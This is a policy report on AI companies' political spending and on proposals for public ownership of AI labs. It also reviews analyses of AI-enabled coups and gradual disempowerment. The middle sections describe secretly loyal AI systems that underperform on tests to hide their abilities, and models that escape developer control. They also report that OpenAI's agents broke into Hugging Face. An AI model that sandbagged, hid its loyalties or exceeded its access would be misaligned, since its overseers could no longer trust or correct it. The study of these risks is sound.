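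The side that spent more than twice as much lost, but its money may still have had an effect. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks may have backfired by making him famous, his supporters' money may have helped, or he may just have been a good candidate, and there is no way to tell these effects apart in a single race.

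Leading the Future also gained no obvious ally. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI company, and he supports a national moratorium on building data centres.

The attack on Bores may have been aimed mainly at other legislators. In 2024 the crypto industry's super PAC spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, who lost, and politicians took note. If the attack on Bores was a similar warning, it does not seem to have worked very well. In November Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of California's and Colorado's AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that Brown won a Senate seat despite $64 million of crypto money spent against him. But these results would not show whether any legislators quietly dropped a bill after watching Bores lose.

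NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million after heavy objections from OpenAI employees. They had no vote on how he spent his own money, but they seem to have changed his mind.

Over the whole campaign, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 won. Leading the Future's better record means little, because many of its candidates had safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found shortly before election day that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Backing a likely winner may give donors access to a politician, but not necessarily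 the politician's agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI regulation that its donors oppose.

### What companies asked for and what they got

A comparison of requests with outcomes is more useful than the totals, though it needs care.

| Issue | What companies wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | OpenAI wanted only federal regulation; Anthropic wanted states to keep their powers until there was a strong federal law | Congress did not ban state AI rules |
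| California's SB 53, on safety disclosure | Anthropic supported it | It became law in September 2025 |
| A federal AI safety law | Anthropic wanted one; Leading the Future's donors wanted a light one | Congress had passed none by the midterms |
| Chip sales to China | Nvidia wanted fewer controls | Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025; a rule on rented chips followed in November 2026 |

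The passage of SB 53 is limited evidence of Anthropic's political influence, because the company may have backed a bill that was already likely to pass. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, Anthropic announced its support in September 2025, the same month the bill became law.

The absence of a federal AI law is also weak evidence that its opponents are powerful. A federal bill needs to pass the House, usually win 60 votes in the Senate, and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Companies that want a law have to win at every stage, while those that oppose one succeed whenever Congress fails to agree, which often happens without their lobbying. Even if both sides had equal influence, the opponents would succeed much more often.

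Companies might also shape how legislators think about AI, which no filing would record. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. She found that senators and industry witnesses both claimed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it and that American companies were building it in line with American values. She thinks the senators took these ideas from the industry, but one of her examples suggests that the wording, at least, did not come from there. Senator Cory Booker used the metaphor of the AI genie being out of the bottle at the first hearing, before an Nvidia executive used it at the third.

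### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The bill is unusually direct evidence of what a lab asks for when it expects little public scrutiny.

Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models, disclose the findings and submit to outside evaluators, whom they could pay. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to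 limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

SB 53, which Anthropic had supported a year earlier, covers much the same subjects. In June 2026 the company had written that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law, so the dispute was over whether this law would be strong. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi thought it clearly wasn't, and accused Anthropic of worrying more about enforcement against itself than about enforcement against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable", but thought it was weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House. He thought it was better on auditors' access to information.

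Bullock also suggested that there was a respectable reason to keep the shutdown power weak, because a president who disliked a company could abuse a stronger power. Anthropic had reason to fear this, since in June the government had forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks without first going to a judge. A court requirement would protect the public from a vindictive president, but it would also protect Anthropic's sales, and the bill's text doesn't show which mattered more to the people who wrote it.

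Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered within days. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that the draft had gone to a few congressional offices and left out some of what Anthropic would like to see passed. Cimino promised to rewrite the clause on state laws to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model, but he stood by the idea of going through a court. Critics with no formal control over Anthropic thus got it to promise a change to the draft, though not the one they most wanted.

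If Congress passes a federal law, its wording could show whether Anthropic influenced it. Matching thresholds would be weak evidence, because Anthropic's draft borrows language from California's laws, which Congress could also have used. A rule that only a judge in Washington can halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, would be stronger evidence, especially if earlier drafts from other sources lacked it.

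## How analyses of concentrated power treat ownership and the state

Anthropic had to ask Congress for the law it wanted, and its leaders still need staff, suppliers and customers to go along with their decisions. Several recent works consider a future in which AI does so much of the work that the people in charge hardly need anyone's agreement. That future may never arrive, so the arguments depend on their premises, some of which can be checked against current events. The writers also disagree about who poses the danger.

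### Whom the systems obey

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems better than the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons development could let a few people, or even one, seize control of an established democracy. They identify three risk factors. A leader could replace soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could build systems that appear to serve an institution but secretly serve their builder. And a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves, so that no one else could match them or check what they were doing.

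These could combine. A chief executive whose AI researchers obeyed only him could have them build a hidden loyalty into the next model, and auditors with weaker systems might not find it.

The argument depends on how much the need for other people's cooperation protects against unlawful plans today. In an invented example, a plan needs 20 people, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is about 12%, compared with about 73% if the plan needs only three people. In practice, people watch what others do before they decide, so nobody could calculate the odds of a coup this way, but a plan that needs fewer people is generally easier to carry out.

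Shareholders play almost no part in the argument. Owning a tenth of a company doesn't give an investor access to its most powerful model. The chief executive can demand unmonitored access by arguing that it would make him more productive, and Forethought expects that employees would find this hard to prevent. He also has a large say in how the company divides its compute. Presidents and generals could demand similar access on national security grounds.

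Owners or directors could still dismiss the chief executive if they knew something was wrong. But a chief executive with secretly loyal AI systems could tell those systems to underperform on tests, which would hide their abilities from everyone else. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board would keep its formal authority but have even less of the information it needs to exercise that authority.

Forethought wants governments to restrain AI companies through regulation, purchasing terms and officials who understand the technology. But it counts heads of state among the people most likely to seize power, because they already command the armed forces and could press for AI systems that follow their orders. It therefore wants several bodies to share oversight, including courts, outside auditors and legislators from all the main parties, and it wants armies to buy AI from more than one developer.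 It is especially hopeful about contracts that let both the company and the government veto dangerous projects.

Forethought reasoned that a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports this, but a government can still turn to a supplier with looser terms.

### Doing without other people's cooperation

Hadshar develops the point about cooperation in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile published by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Anyone directing work on that scale has to convince a lot of people that it is at least acceptable. If AI systems did the work, whoever controlled them would have far fewer people to convince, and threats to strike or resign would be much less effective.

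OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 and got Altman reinstated within days. If AI had been doing most of their research, the board might have been able to let them leave. Altman might likewise have been able to ignore staff who wanted him gone. Automation would help whichever side the AI systems obeyed. That would depend on who controlled access to the systems and how the developers had trained them to respond when two people claimed to be in charge.

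Hadshar also describes ways to concentrate power without a coup. A company could become so rich that governments depended on it. Or people could come to rely on AI advisers that slant their advice towards the companies that built them, and so fail to notice that power was shifting. She admits that this is the least studied of the mechanisms she describes. Musk's changes to Grok show that an owner can alter a chatbot's political answers within days. Journalists and users quickly noticed when Grok praised Hitler, but a slant towards the company's own interests could be much harder to spot.

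The timing of any of this is very uncertain. According to 80,000 Hours, top AI researchers in one survey gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but a 50% chance of it automating every occupation by 2116. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that they depend heavily on the wording. Anthropic's estimates of how much of its research Claude leads are better evidence that automation has begun, at least inside the labs.

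The profile answers several objections. One is that a single dominant developer might take more care over safety because it would have no rivals to race. Hadshar replies that the contest to become that developer could be more reckless than ordinary competition, and that regulation and international agreements could also reduce the risks of racing. Another objection is that people might live very comfortably under a small ruling group. She answers that their comfort would depend entirely on the rulers' goodwill.

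She concedes more to the objection that efforts to prevent concentration could backfire. Stronger government oversight might stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. She therefore favours measures that are hard to abuse, such as transparency and audits for hidden loyalties. These measures are sensible, but they leave open who would act on an audit's findings.

Hadshar disputes the view that the problem is too hard to solve, arguing that almost everyone, including most powerful people, would lose if one small group took over. Forethought similarly argues that even powerful leaders should want safeguards while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This is a good reason to act early, because leaders who come to think they would be the ones to take over no longer have that reason to support safeguards.

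### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's labour. In the United States, labour income is about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%. Governments also need citizens to pay taxes, serve as police and soldiers, and mostly obey the law without being forced to. If AI took over the work and the policing and generated most of the tax revenue, elections might continue, but citizens would have much less bargaining power.

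This argument depends little on who owns the systems. A company that insisted on human control of its decisions would lose business to one that didn't, whoever held the shares, and governments would face similar pressure from rival governments. Kulveit and colleagues think power might even pass to AI itself, because the systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise.

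This is a version of the claim that competition overrides everyone, and it has the same weakness when a company or country is rich enough to resist competitive pressure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A severe chip shortage or a political backlash could interrupt progress, although neither has stopped it so far.

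*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. It argues that governments and companies look after people who earn them money or can threaten their hold on power. A government that lives on oil revenue gains little from educating its people, and many such governments neglect them. Drago and Laine expect the same of governments that live on taxes from AI companies.

They also suggest a way to tell whether this is happening, which is to look at the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. According to The Intelligence Curse, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies provided shares like those, governments would be in the position that Drago and Laine fear. Governments are far from that position, since even Anthropic's entire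 revenue, at its recent rate, is just over 1% of what the US federal government collects.

Oil states have a more mixed history than the comparison with a curse suggests. The Intelligence Curse quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. By 2010 Oman had cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births to 9, while in Equatorial Guinea the infant death rate fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend more on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil, built up a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. All three governments took in large sums from oil, so the results depended more on whether citizens could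 threaten or vote out the people who controlled the money.

A 2019 study that Drago and Laine cite is fairly encouraging for established democracies. It found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine reply that AI would be worse than oil because it could also replace soldiers and officials, and because it wouldn't run out. Their argument therefore depends on AI doing almost everything, including police work. If governments still needed people for that, citizens would keep some of their leverage.

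*The Intelligence Curse* also compares Norway with the Congo, but a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain why Norway fared better. The comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea is closer, but it still covers only two countries. The reader also objected that the scenario seems to assume AI stops improving at the point where it can do every job but isn't yet dangerous.

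### Companies as private rulers

Critics of the large technology companies worry more about the power these companies already have than about future coups. When a cloud provider suspends an account, or a developer forbids a kind of research, its decision is private and contractual, but can have an effect like that of a public rule. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this "private governance". He sees the greatest risk to human rights where a service is important and hard to replace, the company's decisions are opaque, and the people affected have no effective way to appeal.

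Marciniak thinks control of compute, data and distribution matters more than who owns a model's developer. Several competing models may run on the same company's cloud, use the same manufacturer's chips and reach users through the same software, so customers may have less choice than they appear to.

He doesn't claim that concentration by itself violates anyone's rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but it doesn't give people a direct claim against every company decision. His article reviews selected cases, so it can show how harm might arise but not how common it is. In London, for example, a shortage of electricity capacity has delayed housing in areas where data centres compete for access to the grid. Such conflicts have little to do with most of the five decisions, although an authority that refused to connect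 data centres could slow AI development.

Marciniak recommends making it easier to switch providers, paying for public research capacity, and giving people an enforceable right to have decisions reviewed. Easier switching would help customers but do little about an executive with exclusive access to a model that no customer can use.

National-security writers have another worry, that companies will outgrow the state. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The leading labs also understand their systems better than regulators do. Segal thinks they could set technical standards before governments do, or cut off a weaker country in a tax dispute.

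A government can control a technology without paying for it. Segal's own example is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which did the company a lot of harm even though private companies have supposedly outgrown the state. He concludes that the United States has no stable balance between the companies and the state, which is hard to dispute. In China, by contrast, he thinks the Communist Party is clearly in command. DeepSeek's reported return to Nvidia chips suggests that the party's control also has limits.

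### How experts ranked the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over the next five years. They ran three rounds of a Delphi study between September and November 2025. Participants gave anonymous ratings, saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. Experts rated only the risks they knew about.

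Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity if companies and governments carried on as usual. It scored 3.47 out of 5, just behind dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks, which each scored 3.49. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation by 2030 at 18%, with a margin of error from about 12% to 25%, or at 11% with cost-effective precautions. When the researchers asked everyone to name three top concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, making it the second most common choice after weapons and cyberattacks.

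These percentages are probably too high. People who specialise in a risk tend to be more worried about it than others, and some participants had volunteered. The category was also very broad. It included unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. An expert who expected AI companies to become enormously rich at everyone else's expense could have given the category a high rating without expecting anyone to seize a state. The ranking is a reason to take concentrated power seriously, but it doesn't favour Forethought's account over Marciniak's.

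The experts also assigned most of the responsibility for reducing AI risks to governments and developers of general-purpose models and comparatively little to companies that supply computing power or data. Marciniak's analysis suggests that the experts underestimated the suppliers.

### Where the accounts conflict

| Work | Who gains power | Importance of ownership | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
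| Forethought | Executives, heads of state, military officials | Small compared with access | A check if several bodies share oversight, otherwise a danger |
| 80,000 Hours | Whoever controls the AI workforce | Owners gain as wages fall | Could stop a company or seize power itself |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly the AI systems | Small | Loses its reasons to serve citizens |
| Drago and Laine | AI companies and the states that tax them | Smaller than that of democratic institutions | Loses its reasons to serve citizens |
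| Marciniak | Companies with compute, data and distribution | Large, across the whole supply chain | A main part of the remedy |
| Segal | Private labs | Private funding weakens the state | Needs a predictable balance with companies |

The disagreement over ownership and access is partly about speed. The xAI employee who rewrote Grok's instructions had access but no authority, and access was enough until the company noticed. Owners can usually recover control if they find out in time and the damage is easy to undo. Forethought considers systems that could do something irreversible before the owners reacted. If that is possible, legal ownership matters much less than the writers on market power assume, but it will keep much of its importance if AI continues to develop at a pace that boards and courts can follow.

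Forethought and Marciniak both want several independent companies. Forethought wants developers with similar capabilities whose systems can check one another, and Marciniak wants customers to be able to leave. But in *Gradual Disempowerment*, competition pushes people out of decisions, so more competitors could make matters worse. Forethought accepts that a single project for all development could reduce racing and improve security. It still opposes a single project unless other risks make one necessary, because nobody outside it would know enough to detect a hidden loyalty.

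Forethought expected rising costs to leave fewer developers at the frontier, and thought that a lab that automated its research with AI might pull far ahead of its rivals. Both could still happen, but so far the OECD's figures on competition point the other way.

Recent events give more support to Forethought's premise about exclusive access. While Anthropic was holding back Mythos, only a small number of people could use it. The company had safety reasons, which is the kind of justification Forethought expected. Evidence for secret loyalties is much weaker. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their aims, but Forethought cites no case of a company deploying one on someone's behalf.

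The state can be a remedy or a threat, depending partly on which part of it is acting. In Anthropic's case, one court restrained the executive, which supports Forethought's advice to divide oversight among several bodies. But the second court's ruling shows that a company can count on little protection when those bodies disagree.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Forethought recommends, among other things, giving independent auditors deep access to AI companies, and two labs have begun to do something similar. In September Amodei promised to put independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they agreed to outside assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier trial. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the risks from AI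 agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may object to these publicly without revealing what was redacted.

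Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel isn't perfect. Unlike a bank, which doesn't choose its examiners, Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Clubic also reports that METR must keep this team's work from its other staff, even those working with Anthropic on other projects. That protects trade secrets but leaves fewer people able to check the team's conclusions.

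OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work is narrower and mostly temporary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months studying whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

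thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms in detail. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised.

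Another critic, Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This seems likely to discourage the employees with the most to report. OpenAI answered that the field has no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

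It is unclear how much the government influenced this agreement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* suggests that political pressure forced OpenAI into it, but the statement it relies on says only that the assessments also support the company's commitments under the accord. thezvi thinks nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. The company had reasons to want outside approval. Its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and California sued it over this and other incidents the same week as the announcement.

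The evaluators' main power is to publish, so they will affect the five decisions only if a lab changes its plans because of what they find or might find. They mostly look for a different problem from the one that worries Forethought. Apollo, for example, tests whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, whereas a model secretly loyal to a chief executive would be doing what he intended. Some of the same techniques could expose both, because both kinds of model would have to hide their aims. But to find out who had put the loyalty there, auditors would also need the training data, the code and its history, and records of senior executives' instructions.

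## Whether public ownership would change who decides

Outside evaluators can publish what they find, but they have no votes in the companies they examine. Several politicians and executives have proposed making the American public a part-owner of the AI companies, which could give the public votes as well as money. The proposals are a useful test of whether owners direct frontier AI, because if they do, a lab's decisions should change when its owners change.

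### Five per cent

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI produces. Thubron reports in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* that the fund would invest in AI companies and in ordinary businesses that adopt AI. OpenAI left policymakers and the companies to decide where the first money would come from.

By July Altman had a more specific offer, under which OpenAI would give the government 5% of its shares, then worth about $42.6 billion. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* adds that Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta would have to give similar stakes. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*, Altman raised this with President Trump and two cabinet members, and wanted a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's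 oil money and pays residents a dividend. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value 5% of six large companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, at about $800 billion, which they consider far too little for the country's needs.

The talks have produced no announced deal, and Congress would probably have to approve one. Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. In an interview on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the labs but said of taking shares in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The government may also have no fund to hold the shares. Trump ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Columbia Gorge News reported in June 2026 that no such fund existed.

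The Tech Portal's *OpenAI could offer a 5% stake to the US government* (2026) leaves open whether the shares would carry votes, among other questions. Even if they did, a 5% stake would not give the government formal control of any of the five decisions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX under the existing charters. OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors, so the government could not choose any of them, just as Microsoft can't with 27%. At Anthropic, 5% of the Class A shares would carry about 2.5% of general votes. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, the founders could still outvote everyone else.

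Public ownership might have more effect on how the government treats the companies. Engadget reports that Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, until the government took a stake in the chipmaker. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic thought Altman's offer of shares was mainly a way to win the administration's goodwill, according to Mint's *OpenAI mulls 5% US government stake to share AI wealth with Americans*. If so, OpenAI, rather than the government, would be hoping to gain influence through the deal.

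Companies can also share their gains without making the government an owner. Two such plans would leave control with the people who have it now. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, subject to shareholders' approval, to a fund that Anthropic owns. SpaceX and Musk have each promised one SpaceX share to every American child with a government-sponsored investment account. There are almost 70 million such accounts, and Cyprus Mail's *Musk pledges $18bn in SpaceX shares to US children* (2026) puts Musk's holding at about 6.42 billion shares, so he would give up roughly 1% of it.

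### Half of every company

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own enough of the AI companies to be able to block their decisions. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time tax on every company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robots. Each company would pay by issuing new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of the company. Sanders estimates the fund's value at nearly $7 trillion, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

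A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and put as many of its own representatives on each board as the votes allowed. It could fill every seat, because in an ordinary company the candidates with the most votes win and some shareholders never vote. If the owners of 90% of the private shares voted, the fund's 50% stake would give it 50 of every 95 votes cast.

The bill would affect even the labs whose charters limit shareholders' power, because it requires half of each class of share to go to the fund. Anthropic would have to create a second Class F share for the fund. If the two Class F shares split their 50.1% of general votes equally, the fund would have about 25% of the votes from that share and another 25% from its half of Class A. The founders would drop from 50.1% to about 25%. The fund would also hold half of Class T, the stock through which the Long-Term Benefit Trust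 elects four directors, and the bill has no rule for resolving disagreements between the fund and the trust. OpenAI's foundation would have to share its special stock with the fund in the same way.

The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. Other shareholders could not sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit. A director could therefore vote to delay a model that was safe but likely to put many people out of work, which is one of the ways Sanders envisions directors using their votes.

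Employees would find it harder to resist than OpenAI's staff did in 2023, because the fund would own half of any large American lab they might move to. They could still leave for a start-up with less than $200 million in AI revenue. The bill would also make staff expensive to keep, because a company that issued new shares to them would have to give the fund an equal number.

The bill forbids the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies, which would greatly limit what the fund could do about the pace of development. An owner of two rival labs has a reason to stop them racing. In the earlier example with two companies, an owner of half of each would receive 3 if both held back, 2.5 if only one did and 2 if both raced. The restriction is a sensible rule against price-fixing, but it might also stop the fund from imposing the same six-month delay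 on OpenAI and Anthropic, unless a court decided that a safety delay was not competitive conduct.

However, a commission under pressure to deliver the promised payments might want its labs to sell more, sooner. Sanders wants to distribute 5% of the fund's value every year, about $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per American. The fund could not sell shares, so he expects the money to come from dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total, more than ten times Anthropic's recent annualized revenue. Sanders concedes that many AI companies aren't profitable yet.

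Even if the bill passed and the labs changed course, it would be hard to tell whether public ownership was the cause. The bill would also require every AI business to separate from any other business within 90 days. Google could no longer pay for Gemini with its profits from search, and Amazon would probably have to give up its stake in Anthropic or move it. If the labs then released models more slowly, the reason might be the fund's votes or just the lost funding.

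### What earlier stakes changed

Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them since Trump returned to office. The table compares three of the best-known deals with two of the government's rescues during the 2008–2009 financial crisis.

| Company | What the government got | Known effect on a decision |
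|---|---|---|
| Intel (chips) | 9.9% of the shares, no board seats | None from the shares themselves |
| MP Materials (rare earths) | An effective 15%, with promises to support prices and sales | The company agreed to build a second magnet factory |
| U.S. Steel | A golden share, with a veto over plant closures and some other decisions | The company reversed a plan for an Illinois mill |
| General Motors | About 61% after its bankruptcy | The chief executive left before the government had the shares |
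| AIG (insurance) | Nearly 80% | A new chief executive, but disputed bonuses went ahead |

Intel is the precedent Trump mentions most, and it gives the government the weakest rights. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. According to the news outlet SAN, it can buy another 5% of the company if Intel loses majority control of its factories. That option could discourage Intel from selling them, because exercising it would dilute the other shareholders, but this influence comes from a contract rather than from votes. The government paid $8.9 billion for its stake, which was worth about $41 billion by October 2026, after a peak of $61 billion.

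The veto at U.S. Steel has the clearest effect. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel slabs at its mill in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive that the government would use its golden share to block the plan. The company dropped it, so the veto counts as a determinant.

The Pentagon became MP Materials' largest shareholder, but it also guaranteed a minimum price for the company's main product and a market for the new factory's magnets. Those guarantees probably explain the factory better than the shares do, because assured sales give a company a good reason to build.

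The rescues suggest that lending to a desperate company gives a government more power than owning a healthy one. The Obama administration got General Motors' chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign in March 2009, when the company needed more loans to survive. Once the government owned a majority of GM, it said it would stay out of daily management. AIG had to accept a new chief executive as part of its rescue in 2008. Six months later, with the government holding almost 80%, AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses because officials thought its contracts required them. This fits Hart's account of financing, in which investors take control when things go badly.

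By that reasoning, a golden share would change more at an AI lab than 5% of the stock. A government could use one to block a release or the sale of the company. It would be much less useful for getting a lab to do something, such as spend more on safety, because a veto can only stop plans. China's golden shares have had no known effect of either kind on a frontier model.

The US government may also get what it wants from a company without owning shares in it. In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, in which the government had no stake, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him over alleged misconduct. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that the board had earlier made clear he would not return, and that it allegedly changed its mind under intense lobbying from the White House. According to Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*,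 Huang denies that Trump pressured the board but acknowledges that the administration gave the directors assurances. Sen also notes that Trump personally owned about 370,000 Nvidia shares at the end of September, so it isn't clear whether he was acting only for the state.

### Owner and regulator

A government that profits from a lab may be reluctant to regulate it. Kalash considers this the main danger of public stakes, and worries that a part-owner would be lenient on antitrust cases and product liability. He wants a separate fund to hold the shares, with few or no votes, and a rule that ownership never exempts a company from the law. These precautions would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would also remove nearly every way the public's ownership could change a decision. Kalash would accept that, because he wants the public to share in the money without political control.

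The conflict of interest looks small at a 5% stake. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, which gives it a larger interest in OpenAI's profits than the stake would. If a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government's holding would lose about $4.3 billion, a very small sum in the federal budget. If Sanders's fund fell by a tenth, it would lose $700 billion, and each American's yearly payment would drop by about $100. Voters would notice that, and would probably complain to a regulator who ordered a long delay.

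Another objection is that politicians would use the shares for their own ends. A president who controlled half the shares in every lab could press all of them to change what their models say about him. Sanders's bill tries to prevent this with five-year terms, a limit of four commissioners from one party, and a rule that the president can dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The same wording protected members of the Federal Trade Commission, but Trump still dismissed two of them in March 2025. Senate and House leaders would also draw up the lists from which the president chose, so a party that controlled both chambers could write all seven lists.

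Sanders answers that executives now make these decisions without any accountability to the public. His bill would at least make the commission publish its votes every quarter, whereas no such record exists of what the White House told Nvidia's directors. If presidents will pressure AI companies anyway, requiring them to do it by recorded vote has some merit. But a president with a fund could still pressure companies through private calls too.

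### One project run by the government

Some people expect the state to go much further than buying shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI to automate AI research and soon produce systems far more capable than people, which would decide the military balance between countries. He thought private labs could not protect such systems from Chinese spies and no government would leave them under a start-up's control. In his view, the companies might remain private in name but work for the government much as defence contractors do.

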